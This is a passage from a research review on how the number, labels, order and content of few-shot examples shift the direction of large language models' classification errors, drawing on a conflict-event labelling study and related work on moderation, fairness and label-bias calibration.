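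The hypothesis that the wider examples caused OLMo's jump is untested, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Looting and torture are not typical of battles, so their category would have to widen a long way to include 27 more battles. The larger prompt also adds two battle examples, which might widen the battle category as well. With the same additions, Llama put fewer battles in the looting and torture category. A simple experiment would be to replace the torture and looting examples with two kidnappings by separatists, keeping the count at five. If OLMo's bias fell back, the content of the examples would be the likely cause.

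### Overlap, missing categories and missing results

The examples come from the same country datasets as the test events, and scoring their ambiguity required running models on them. Some examples may therefore also be in the test set, where a model could copy the answer from its prompt. The effect would be small, since five battles are 1.5% of the 339 in the test set and five attacks on civilians are 1.4% of the 362. Copying correct answers would also reduce errors, so it can't explain a rise in condemned battles.

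A more serious gap is that, for the few-shot prompts, Muki and Owolabi report only confusions between battles and violence against civilians. For the prompts without examples, they publish full tables of which categories the models confused. With three examples per category, OLMo may already have mislabeled some of the 27 additional condemned battles as explosions or strategic developments, in which case the two extra examples replaced one wrong label with another. The study doesn't report overall accuracy for the few-shot prompts, so it isn't clear whether the models got better or worse at the task as a whole.

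Few-shot results for Nigeria would have been the most useful addition. The Nigerian test set has more battles, and results on it would have shown whether OLMo's jump happens on a second set of events. They would also have tested the examples in a different country, since the recognizable places in them, such as Bamenda and Maroua, are in Cameroon. Without examples, both Mistral and OLMo were almost perfectly balanced in Nigeria, so a jump there would have been easy to see.

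### Model size

The suggestion that larger models are more fragile has the weakest support. It rests largely on the balance that Llama, the smallest of the four models, reached with five examples per category. Even if size had no effect, the smallest model would still come out best one time in four.

The results for the two models with 7 billion weights also fit the claim poorly. Between three and five examples per category, OLMo's bias difference rose by 7.6 points more than Mistral's. Assuming independence as before, z for that gap is 2.4, so the two models probably responded differently to the same added examples despite their equal size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to test several sizes of one model family, trained on similar data, with several sets of examples for each.

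## Other studies that compare fewer and more examples

Examples also shift the direction of errors on tasks unrelated to armed conflict. Five studies, on human rights, money laundering, toxic language, learning styles and yes-or-no questions, give enough detail to work out both kinds of error. Each compares a prompt without examples to prompts with one fixed number of examples, so it can show a lean that shrinks, grows or changes sign, but not a rebound, which takes at least three different numbers of examples to detect. Most studies that test more numbers of examples report only an overall score.

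### Verdicts on human rights and money laundering

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four language models whether chatbot responses respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared the models' judgments with those of expert annotators. The condemning error is calling an acceptable response a violation, and the excusing error is accepting a violation. The few-shot prompt added two acceptable responses and two violations to the detailed instructions in the zero-shot prompt, so only the examples changed, unlike in the conflict study.

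The published counts give these error rates, in percent. As before, a positive difference is a lean towards condemning.

| Model | No examples: condemned, excused | Difference | Four examples: condemned, excused | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2, 10.2 | +1.0 | 9.5, 11.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6, 18.0 | −9.4 | 6.4, 18.8 | −12.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.8, 20.9 | −14.1 | 6.0, 23.5 | −17.5 |
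| Fanar | 0.9, 74.3 | −73.4 | 2.7, 54.8 | −52.1 |

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok each became about three points more lenient. This moved GPT-4o-mini from strict to lenient overall, and moved Gemini and Grok, which were already lenient, further from balance. If the runs are treated as independent, each of these shifts is only 1.6 to 2.0 standard errors, so none is secure on its own. Fanar, a Qatari model, became stricter, by 6.5 standard errors. However, its safety filter blocked about a third of the responses, and the number Fanar judged differed between the two prompts.

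Most of this looks like a shift in the models' threshold for calling something a violation. Signal detection theory measures how well a classifier separates two classes with d′, the distance between them in standard deviations. The two error rates determine d′ if the evidence for each class follows a normal curve of the same width. It barely changed for GPT-4o-mini (2.49 to 2.50) and Grok (2.30 to 2.28), and rose slightly for Gemini (2.28 to 2.41) and Fanar (1.72 to 1.81). Raad and colleagues similarly conclude that examples change how strictly the models judge more than how well they detect violations.

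Raad and colleagues also tried the prompts on 711 responses that the experts had called partly aligned with human rights, so neither accepting nor condemning them is simply right. Without examples, the share a model accepted minus the share it condemned ranged from −25 points for GPT-4o-mini to +82 for Fanar. With four examples, it ranged from −18 to +52. The researchers stress that the four models stayed in the same order, and conclude that strictness depends on the model, not the prompt. But four examples closed a third of the gap between the strictest and most lenient models, a large effect for such a short addition. This result comes from one particular set of examples, half of them borderline cases with a forced label.

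*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested money laundering detection, where results without examples were more extreme. Seven open-weight reasoning models classified synthetic bank transfers as illicit or benign. Without examples, six of the seven flagged at least 97.8% of the illicit transfers, but also nearly all the benign ones. With 12 examples, eight illicit and four benign, every model flagged fewer transfers. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, flagged 79.2% of illicit transfers, down from 99.5%.

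This reduced the lean but did not improve the verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B's published precision implies that it still flagged about 81% of the benign transfers, so it was as likely to flag a benign transfer as a guilty one. The models had little chance of doing better, because the prompts contained a placeholder where they should have identified the transfer to judge. In 324 of 3,753 cases, the transfer was missing from the text. The result still shows that examples can change how often a model flags transfers, even when it has almost no information to judge them by.

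### Toxic language: the choice of examples matters as much as their presence

The usual worry in content moderation is over-flagging. Wang, Yu and colleagues found in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) that offensive words made all eleven models they tested more likely to flag harmless comments, but about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o flagged contained no such words.

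Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, compared prompts with no examples and with 20, ten per class, on five sets of social media posts. They chose the examples in three ways: the posts that annotators disagreed on most, posts with a typical level of disagreement, and random posts. Each selection appeared once grouped by label and once shuffled. They report only F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, but their figures are enough to recover both error rates. If P is the number of toxic posts, N the number of others, F₊ the F1 score for the toxic class and F₋ the score for the other class, then:

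2P(1 − F₊) = (2 − F₊) × missed posts + F₊ × false alarms

2N(1 − F₋) = (2 − F₋) × false alarms + F₋ × missed posts

The paper also gives macro-F1, which is the average of F₊ and F₋. Solving the two equations gives the false alarm rate minus the miss rate, to within about one percentage point. Positive values mean a lean towards flagging.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3 8B, sexism | Llama 3 70B, sexism | Qwen2.5 7B, offensive tweets |
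| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +58 | +34 | +39 |
| Most disputed, grouped | +2 | +25 | −27 |
| Most disputed, shuffled | +14 | +26 | −16 |
| Typical, grouped | +13 | +24 | −18 |
| Typical, shuffled | +32 | +13 | 0 |
| Random, grouped | +15 | +32 | +6 |
| Random, shuffled | +42 | +22 | +17 |

Twenty examples reduced the lean of both Llama models every time, but Qwen2.5 7B ended up anywhere from clearly over-flagging to clearly under-flagging. The standard deviation across the six prompts is about 14 points for Llama 3 8B, 6 for Llama 3 70B and 17 for Qwen.

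OLMo's jump between three and five examples per category would be in doubt if example sets of equal size differed by a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The spread here is at least twice that, but it comes from different models and tasks and mixes changes in the examples' content with changes in their order. It therefore doesn't carry over directly to OLMo, though it suggests that a standard deviation of 2.8 points would be modest.

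Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted unusable answers as "not toxic". Without examples, up to 84% of Qwen2.5 72B's answers were unusable, so the other models' leans may also partly reflect how well they followed the answer format.

The variety of the examples can matter too. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on toxicity, spam and negative film reviews. When they merged the three into one "harmful" category, Llama 3.1 8B caught about as many harmful texts as before but flagged far more harmless ones. Adding definitions of the categories reduced these false alarms without losing the harmful texts. Zhang et al. attribute the extra false alarms to the mixed examples giving the model a broader notion of harm. Similarly, examples of torture and looting may have widened OLMo's category of violence against civilians.

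They also tested Llama on posts from the social network Mastodon, always with 48 examples. With examples from the public datasets, it flagged 20.3% of harmless posts and missed 11.7% of harmful ones. With examples from Mastodon and a written reason for each label, it flagged 1.9% and missed 20.0%. Llama went from having a higher rate of false alarms than misses to the reverse, although the number of examples stayed the same. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because half of the test posts were ones that Llama had already flagged with a 48-example prompt, so the test contains unusually many harmless posts that such a prompt wrongly flags.

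### The same shifts where nobody is to blame

These shifts are no weaker on neutral labels, which suggests that the labels' moral content doesn't cause them. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash guess students' learning styles from 153 conversations with a tutoring chatbot. The correct labels came from a questionnaire the students filled in. Each model classified every conversation both without examples and with 60 examples.

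The sharpest change was in GPT-4o's classification of "intuitive" learners, who prefer concepts and possibilities to concrete facts. It classified 11 of 39 correctly without examples and none with 60 examples, while its score on "sensing" learners rose from 96 to 112 of 114. All 11 changes among the intuitive learners were from correct to incorrect, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

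The table gives the lean on each scale, calculated as the difference between the two classes' error rates in percentage points.

| Scale | Model | No examples | 60 examples | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing or intuitive | GPT-4o | 56 to sensing | 98 to sensing | Grew |
| Sensing or intuitive | Gemini | 81 to sensing | 84 to sensing | Grew slightly |
| Sequential or global | GPT-4o | 68 to sequential | 77 to sequential | Grew |
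| Sequential or global | Gemini | 83 to sequential | 62 to sequential | Shrank |
| Active or reflective | GPT-4o | 60 to reflective | 28 to active | Changed sign |
| Active or reflective | Gemini | 93 to active | 79 to active | Shrank |

The examples were not balanced, because Zamanifard and colleagues drew them at random from a skewed distribution and made the classes only as even as that distribution allowed. If the 60 examples matched the full group, about 45 were sensing learners and 15 were intuitive. A model that learned to favor the more common label would produce GPT-4o's result on the sensing-intuitive scale.

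The same explanation doesn't account for the sign change. Active and reflective learners were almost equally common, at 80 and 73, so the examples should have been close to even. Yet GPT-4o went from strongly favouring "reflective" to moderately favouring "active", while its number of correct answers barely changed, from 88 to 85. Its threshold moved past the neutral point, but it got no better at telling the two groups apart. The study drew five sets of 60 examples but used each set for a different fifth of the students, so the results don't show how much a different set would have changed the answers for the same students. A short conversation about a set problem may also contain little evidence of anyone's learning style.

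In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They found that the models answered "no" too often when asked to confirm an answer to a hard question, and concluded that four examples partly reduced this bias.

However, their recall and precision figures suggest that adding examples can overcorrect a model's bias. Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are right, so recall divided by precision gives the number of "yes" answers per true "yes" case. With examples added, Llama 3 8B went from 57 "yes" answers for every 100 true ones to 133 on school mathematics problems. Mistral 7B went from 31 to 139, and Qwen2 7B from 83 to 128. All three went from saying "yes" too rarely to saying it too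 often. Gemma 7B already said "yes" too often without examples, and hardly changed with them.

The F1 scores don't show this, because a model that always says "yes" scores about 0.67 when roughly half the correct answers are "yes". Examples raised Llama's score from 0.43 to 0.62 and Mistral's from 0.25 to 0.64, but most of this apparent improvement could come from saying "yes" more. On logic puzzles, Llama and Qwen moved towards a balance of "yes" and "no" answers, Mistral moved slightly past it, and Gemma moved further towards "no".

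Results also depend on the model when the number of examples is fixed. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models can identify phrases such as "take a walk", in which the verb carries little meaning. With one example per class, Llama 3.1 8B output "yes" too often, Qwen 2.5 output "no" too often, and GPT-OSS-20B was fairly balanced. The conflict study found a similar split between models given the same prompt.

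### What happens across several counts

Studies that compare three or more example counts confirm that adding examples can make a classifier worse. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for detecting hyperpartisan news fell from 0.751 with one random example to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. For Bengali hate speech, *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) reports the best result with three examples per label, the smallest number tested, and worse results with more, up to 20. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes a U-shaped curve for Llama 3.3 70B, whose performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more.

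On other tasks, scores rise quickly and then level off. In *AfriHate* (2025), which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, Mistral 7B's average score out of 100 was 13 without examples, 39 with five and 41 with ten. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving on vaccine misinformation at about eight examples. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which covers toxicity, examples helped only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only with three or more.

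Stronger models seem steadier as examples are added, at least in their overall scores. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on cancer misinformation with zero to five examples. GPT-5.5 scored 0.885 without examples and peaked at 0.896 with two. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) found that small models got worse at financial misinformation with more examples, while larger ones improved. It also found that models in a "thinking" mode gained more than models from the same families without it. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 45.2% without examples to 57.5% with eight.

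However, a score that stays the same when examples are added is weak evidence that the model's lean also stays the same. In the cancer study, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 had almost the same F1 without examples (0.888 and 0.885), but GPT-4o missed 3% of the misinformation and GPT-5.5 missed 9%. A single model's miss rate can also differ that much between two prompts with the same score.

Outside the conflict study, the closest result to a rebound comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on moderation. They simulated a user who doesn't mind toxic language by adding a few toxic texts labelled "benign" to a prompt with examples of spam and negative reviews. When the prompt contained few other examples, one or two such texts were enough to make Llama let toxic posts through. As the number of other examples grew towards 128, Llama increasingly went back to blocking toxic posts. With four or more relabelled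 texts, it continued to let them through. None of the other examples was a toxic text, so they didn't contradict the user's preference, but they did add to the general association between unpleasant content and the label "harmful". The effect therefore depended on how many examples of each kind the prompt contained, and can't be explained by the total alone.

### Confidence follows its own course

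The 2023 calibration study by Zhang and colleagues is the best-known report of an effect that first worsens and then improves as examples are added. It is well designed to test this because the researchers drew new examples for every test item and repeated each experiment ten times, so no single set of examples could produce the curve. But calibration error doesn't distinguish between directions of error, so it would be the same if every false accusation were replaced by a false excuse made with the same confidence.

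Only two of the four classification tasks reported for LLaMA 30B clearly show this curve, the film reviews and a test of whether a speaker is committed to a claim. On the second, the calibration error rose from 0.069 without examples to 0.312 with one, then fell to 0.181 with eight. On news topics, one example cut the error from 0.261 to 0.043, and it stayed low with more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the error rose slightly, from 0.023 to 0.058.

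A side experiment with LLaMA 7B separated the number of examples from their variety. With eight different film reviews as examples, accuracy was 95%. When the extra examples only repeated the first one, accuracy was 82% or 61%, depending on the form of the repetition, and calibration error was higher.

Later work has linked confidence to the direction of errors without testing the link. Yu and colleagues suggest that examples reduce the excess of "no" answers by improving calibration, but they didn't measure calibration for the prompts with examples. Raad and colleagues found that their judges used more of a nine-point severity scale when given examples. They describe this as better calibration, but they had no expert severity ratings to compare with the judges' ratings.

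### Directions of change compared

The moderation study by Zhang, Zhang and Mi has the most suitable design for normative labels. It tests up to eight prompt sizes, uses three random draws of examples, and plots both missed texts and false alarms for Llama. However, it averages the draws, which hides the variation between sets of the same size, and it doesn't discuss how the balance of errors changes with prompt size. None of the studies repeats the conflict study's comparison of 18 and 30 examples across six categories.

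There is even less evidence on current reasoning models. The money-laundering study reports both error rates, but for prompts that didn't identify the transfer. *All That Glisters* includes confusion matrices in an appendix, but its discussion of examples covers only accuracy.

| Task and study | Labels | Models | Examples in total | Sets of examples | Direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
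| Human rights, Raad and colleagues | Normative | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Fanar | 0, 4 | 1 | One shrank, two grew, one changed sign |
| Money laundering, Nitarach and colleagues | Normative | Seven open-weight reasoning models | 0, 12 | 1 | Shrank in all seven, with no real gain in separation |
| Sexism and offensive tweets, Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco | Normative | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0, 20 | 3 per task, each in two orders | Shrank for Llama; shrank or changed sign for Qwen |
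| Toxicity, spam and reviews, Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Partly normative | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B | 0 to 128, or 0 to 192 for the merged task | 3 random draws, averaged | Overall scores mostly rose; direction not traced in the discussion |
| Learning styles, Zamanifard and colleagues | Neutral | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0, 60 | 5, for different students | Three grew, two shrank, one changed sign |
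| Yes-or-no questions, Yu and colleagues | Neutral | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2 7B | 0, 4 | Not given in the main text | Mostly shrank or changed sign; grew for Gemma on two tasks |
| Confidence, Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Neutral | LLaMA 30B | 0 to 8 | New draw for each item, ten repeats | Not measured |

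## Experiments that change the labels, order and content of the examples

Each example in a prompt has a label, a position and a text, and any of these can change a classifier's predictions. Researchers can separate their effects by keeping the number of examples fixed and changing one feature at a time.

### Frequent labels, late labels and common words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, ran an early set of these experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They drew ten sets of four labelled film reviews and gave each set to a small version of GPT-3 in every possible order. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

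They traced this instability to three tendencies. One was that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt. On a fact-completion test, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, but only 24.7% would have if all its answers had been correct. They also found that a single example can lower accuracy because the model repeats that example's label. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

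GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this could outweigh the effect of the more common label. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

The third tendency, which comes from training rather than the prompt, was to prefer label names that are common words. GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", although the 14 topics were equally frequent in the test. Across the topics, the correlation between how common a name is on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

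According to Zhao and colleagues, all three effects usually cause a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 rated many negative reviews as more than 50% likely to be positive. When the researchers raised the threshold for a positive label to 68%, accuracy reached 94%. The model could already distinguish positive from negative reviews, but the 50% threshold was too low for that prompt.

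Newer models still react to the arrangement of the examples, though the average effects are modest. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, presented at ICCS 2025, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues ran almost 10,000 tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks: detecting emotions in tweets, detecting sarcasm, comparing word meanings, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The balanced prompts had one, two or three examples per class. With two or three, the examples were either grouped by class or alternated between classes, and the classes ran from most common to rarest or the reverse. They repeated each setup with ten draws of examples and used the same draws for every arrangement, so the differences between arrangements can't come from which examples were drawn.

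Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 score over the four tasks ranged from 0.714 to 0.741 depending on the arrangement of the examples. The two larger models' averages varied by 0.015 or less. These scores are also averaged over ten draws, so they naturally vary less than the scores of the best and worst single prompts that Zhao and colleagues compared. Scores on individual tasks varied more. When sarcastic and sincere examples alternated, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.778 if the last example was sarcastic and 0.706 if it was sincere.

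Class balance mattered most for rare labels. Only 9% of the tweets expressed optimism, so a random draw of examples often contained few optimistic tweets or none. Giving every class the same number of examples raised the F1 score for optimism in 14 of 15 comparisons. All three models did best when the optimistic tweets came last, as a block just before the test text. In that order, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.633, up from 0.568 with random draws. These results are consistent with models favouring labels that appear often and labels that appear late in the prompt. But F1 doesn't show how much more often the models answered "optimism".

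A frequent label doesn't always attract answers, however. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, had GPT-3.5 predict from personal records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In one experiment they started with examples of women, half of them labelled as high earners, and then changed every label to "high income". The published precision and recall imply that the share of "high income" answers fell from 43% to 27%, although a pull towards frequent labels should have raised it. With examples of men it fell from 31% to 20%. The experiment used a single draw of examples, and changing the labels made half of them false, which may itself have affected the answers. Still, the result suggests that counting labels is not a reliable way to predict which answer a model will favour.

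### Three kinds of label bias

Label frequency and label order are features of the prompt, while the preference for "book" over "artist" would be there without any examples. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, built this distinction into a classification and added a new kind of bias:

- **Vanilla-label bias** is a preference for the label name itself, as with "book".
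- **Context-label bias** comes from the prompt, including its examples, their order and its template. The run of "negative" answers after a final negative review is a case of it.
- **Domain-label bias** comes from the typical vocabulary of the texts to be classified.

The paper's main example of domain-label bias is a test of hate speech detection on tweets. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probability when the tweet was replaced with random English words. When the random words came from the dataset's tweets, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95. Random strings of words don't express hate toward anyone, so the model was reacting to the vocabulary alone.

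Fei and colleagues measure this effect by comparing the two sets of probabilities:

Domain-label bias = ½ × the sum over all labels of |P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the dataset)|

If "no preference" means 0.50 for each label, the hate speech case gives ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. A value of 0 would mean the vocabulary makes no difference.

Adding examples did little to reduce this bias. GPT-J labeled most tweets hateful whichever examples it received, although the two classes were nearly equal in size. On three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), its average F1 score out of 100 was 56.0 with no examples, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. The corresponding scores for GPT-3 were 51.5, 47.4 and 48.0. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones on tasks of this kind.

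Domain-label bias is a particular risk for normative labels. The texts that people screen for hate or abuse are full of unpleasant words, and those words are associated with the condemning label in ordinary writing.

### Which of these biases could explain the conflict results

Label frequency can't explain why the models in the conflict study leaned towards condemning, because Muki and Owolabi gave every category the same number of examples.

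With five examples per category, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all leaned towards violence against civilians (V). A pull towards later labels would not explain this. The examples were grouped by category, with V first, battles (B) second and strategic developments last, so such a pull would favour strategic developments most, and battles more than V.

The order of these two categories may also have had no effect. In Zhao and colleagues' fact-completion test, GPT-3 overused the answer from the first of four examples by 8.5 percentage points and the answer from the second by 8.3, compared with 14.3 and 16.1 points for the last two. V and B were the first two of six groups, so neither was close to the new event.

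A tendency to choose the first label would be consistent with the lean towards condemning, since V comes first both among the examples and in the list of categories. But the direction of order effects varies. On the word-meaning task, where the two classes were equally common, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with one class last when the examples were grouped by class, and with the other class last when they alternated. Swapping the V and B examples and rerunning the conflict prompts would be an easy way to settle whether example order causes the lean.

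The label names are also an unlikely cause. The models had to answer with single letters, and "B" is probably the more familiar answer because it appears in so many multiple-choice tests, which would favour "battle". A fixed preference for a letter should also show up in both countries. Without examples, however, Mistral leaned towards condemning in Cameroon but not in Nigeria.

Of the three kinds of bias, domain-label bias is the best candidate to explain why Gemma and Llama lean so strongly when given no examples. Notes about armed conflict are full of words such as "killed" and "attacked", whether the victims were fighters or villagers, and a model may connect those words with a category called "violence". The effect could be stronger in some countries than in others, because the notes differ.

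Domain-label bias is a less clear explanation for OLMo's jump between three and five examples per category, since the test notes stayed the same. The added examples would have had to strengthen the vocabulary's effect on OLMo's answers. Researchers could check this by giving OLMo random words from the notes under both prompts and measuring the probability of V. A higher probability under the larger prompt would mean that the added examples increased OLMo's general tendency to answer V. Otherwise, they changed how OLMo interpreted particular events.

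### False cues and definitions

A set of examples with equal numbers of each label can still be biased, because the texts may differ in ways unrelated to the task. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models pick up text length as a false cue, using seven two-class tasks and five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. The standard prompt contained the eight longest texts from one class and the eight shortest from the other. They then divided the test texts into six groups by length. A model that ignored length would do about equally well on short and long texts of the same class.

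Accuracy fell on texts whose length didn't match that of the examples for their class. The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and usually grew with more, up to the maximum of 32. On one dataset, a difference of about three words between the average lengths of the two classes was enough to produce it. Within one model family, the effect didn't consistently increase or decrease with model size.

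These results show that adding examples can make a classifier worse even when the labels stay perfectly balanced, because each new example that fits the false pattern strengthens it. Length is a poor explanation for OLMo's jump. By a simple word count, the conflict study's V examples average three words longer than its B examples in the smaller prompt but only about one word longer in the larger one, so the length cue became weaker as OLMo's lean grew. Another false cue could still have become stronger.

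Examples can also reduce a model's reliance on a false cue. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 texts in which length predicted the class, which built the bias into the weights. A prompt with 16 examples of the opposite pattern counteracted it. Whether examples reduce or amplify bias therefore depends on the model's existing bias and on how the examples relate to it.

A definition adds content to the prompt without adding examples, and it too can shift errors in either direction. For *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher broke 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack or its possible consequences, and recombined these into new definitions with uniform wording. They tested the new definitions on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL, using 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. About 68% of the texts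 were hate speech.

Llama 3 flagged too many harmless texts. Adding a definition to the prompt made it flag even more of them, but it missed less hate speech. Mistral tended to miss hate speech, and a definition reduced its false alarms. In both models, the definition reduced the less common type of error. A definition that helps Llama 3 catch more hate speech therefore may not do the same for Mistral.

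The wording of a definition can help a model separate hate speech from harmless text, or it can just change how readily the model labels text as hate speech. When the definition said that attacks on a person's opinions or character are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading harmless texts fell from 34.8% without a definition to 23.3%, but its error rate on two harder kinds of real hate speech rose from about 20% to 29%. When the definition instead said that hate speech can be implicit, error rates fell on all three kinds of text by between 1 and 6.5 percentage points, so the model separated the classes slightly better.

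Even the best model, Llama 3, still misclassified 93.75% of the texts that mention hate speech in order to oppose it, such as a sentence saying that anyone who makes a hateful remark is a bigot. Melis and colleagues take this as a sign that models still rely on particular words and sentence structures, which is also how domain-label bias works.

### Choosing examples for demographic fairness

Other studies test whether the choice of examples can make a classifier treat groups of people more equally. They usually measure this by comparing groups such as women and men, much as the conflict study compares state and non-state actors.

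Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared six approaches on 12 models and three datasets: biographies, tweets and hateful posts. One approach used no examples. The other five used ten examples, chosen

- at random,
- for their similarity to the test text,
- for their diversity,
- from the same demographic group as the person in the test text, or
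- to represent all the groups.

Adding random examples improved the overall score about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time. On average, using no examples was fairest, closely followed by choosing similar examples. Choosing examples that matched the demographic group did worst on both overall score and fairness.

The effect of examples differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. On the hateful posts, Aguirre and colleagues scored fairness as 100 minus the largest gap in recall between racial groups. Ten random examples lowered the score of OpenAI's davinci-003 from 84.7 to 74.0 and raised the score of Google's Flan-UL2 from 71.0 to 83.8. A model can also score as fair by performing equally badly for every group, as several of the fairest models did, with results worse than random guessing. The researchers had planned to test five examples as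 well as ten, but stopped after finding no meaningful difference between the two.

Hu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion after testing five commercial models on tables of personal data. With no examples, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for women only 41% as often as for men. The figure rose to 65% with examples balanced by gender and income, and to 68% with examples of women only. Most of the gain therefore came from adding balanced examples, although the researchers stress the benefit of prioritising the minority group. They also measured the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates. The larger of the two gaps was almost the same with balanced examples (0.188) as with examples of women only (0.186).

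They also changed the gender stated in the examples while keeping the jobs, education and all other details the same. Relabelling women as men lowered the ratio of predicted high incomes from 71% to 59%, and relabelling men as women raised it from 51% to 59%. This is good evidence that the stated gender itself had an effect.

In a more recent paper, *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues asked models to identify the emotion in sentences about people whose names or pronouns suggested a gender or race. They chose the examples in four ways, including at random and by similarity, and every method produced some prompts with both high accuracy and high bias.

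Their clearest case is OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. Without examples, it recognised sadness in 52% of the sad sentences about women and 68% of those about men. With one random set of examples, it recognised sadness in 88% of the sentences about women but only 42% of those about men, and it mislabelled more than half of the sad sentences about men as fear. The gap between the groups reversed and nearly tripled, from 16 percentage points to 46.

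Guo and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples can amplify bias, but their evidence is mainly about the worst case. They compare the highest bias across several random draws with the highest bias without examples. With few-shot prompts, bias varies with the choice of examples as well as the test data, so the highest value can rise even if the average doesn't. The worst case is still a danger for someone who will use a single prompt.

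A more systematic way to choose examples is to measure what each one contributes. In *DemoShapley* (2024), Xie, Luo and colleagues start with an empty prompt, add examples one at a time in many random orders, and average the change in performance each example produces. They report that the examples with the highest averages improve fairness as well as accuracy, although adding too many can make results worse even when each has a positive average. Researchers could measure how much each of the 30 conflict examples changes the legitimization bias difference in the same way, starting with the torture and looting examples in the larger prompt.

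None of these methods controls the direction of normative errors. A set of examples could make a model equally likely to mislabel soldiers' and rebels' battles as attacks on civilians, but the model could still make that error too often for both sides.

### Correcting the label prior

Instead of searching for better examples, a user can keep the prompt and correct the model's answers afterwards. Most methods estimate the label prior, the pull towards each label whatever the text, and then discount it. If C is the prompt with its examples, x the text and y a label, the procedure is:

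1. Read the model's probability for each label, P(y | x, C).
2. Estimate the label prior under the same prompt, P̄(y | C).
3. Divide the first by the second, and choose the label with the highest result.

The methods differ in how they carry out the second step. In an invented example, a model must choose between V and B. It reads a note about a battle and gives V a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40, so it wrongly answers V.

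**An empty input.** Zhao and colleagues replace the text with three inputs that have no content ("N/A", a symbol for a missing word, and an empty string) and average the results. With two film reviews as examples, one positive and one negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, when an unbiased model would give 50%. Suppose the conflict model gives empty inputs 0.55 for V and 0.45 for B. The corrected scores are 0.60 ÷ 0.55 = 1.09 for V and 0.40 ÷ 0.45 = 0.89 for B, so the answer is still V.

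**Random in-domain words.** Fei and colleagues build 20 strings of random words from the texts to be classified, each as long as an average text, and average the model's probabilities over them. These averages also include the vocabulary's effect on which label the model favours. If they are 0.70 for V and 0.30 for B, the original scores of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86 for V and 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.33 for B, and the answer changes to B.

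**A batch of test texts.** Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's probabilities over M real, unlabelled texts:

P̄(y | C) = (1/M) × [P(y | x₁, C) + … + P(y | x_M, C)]

If the average is 0.65 for V and 0.35 for B, the scores are 0.92 and 1.14, and the answer is again B.

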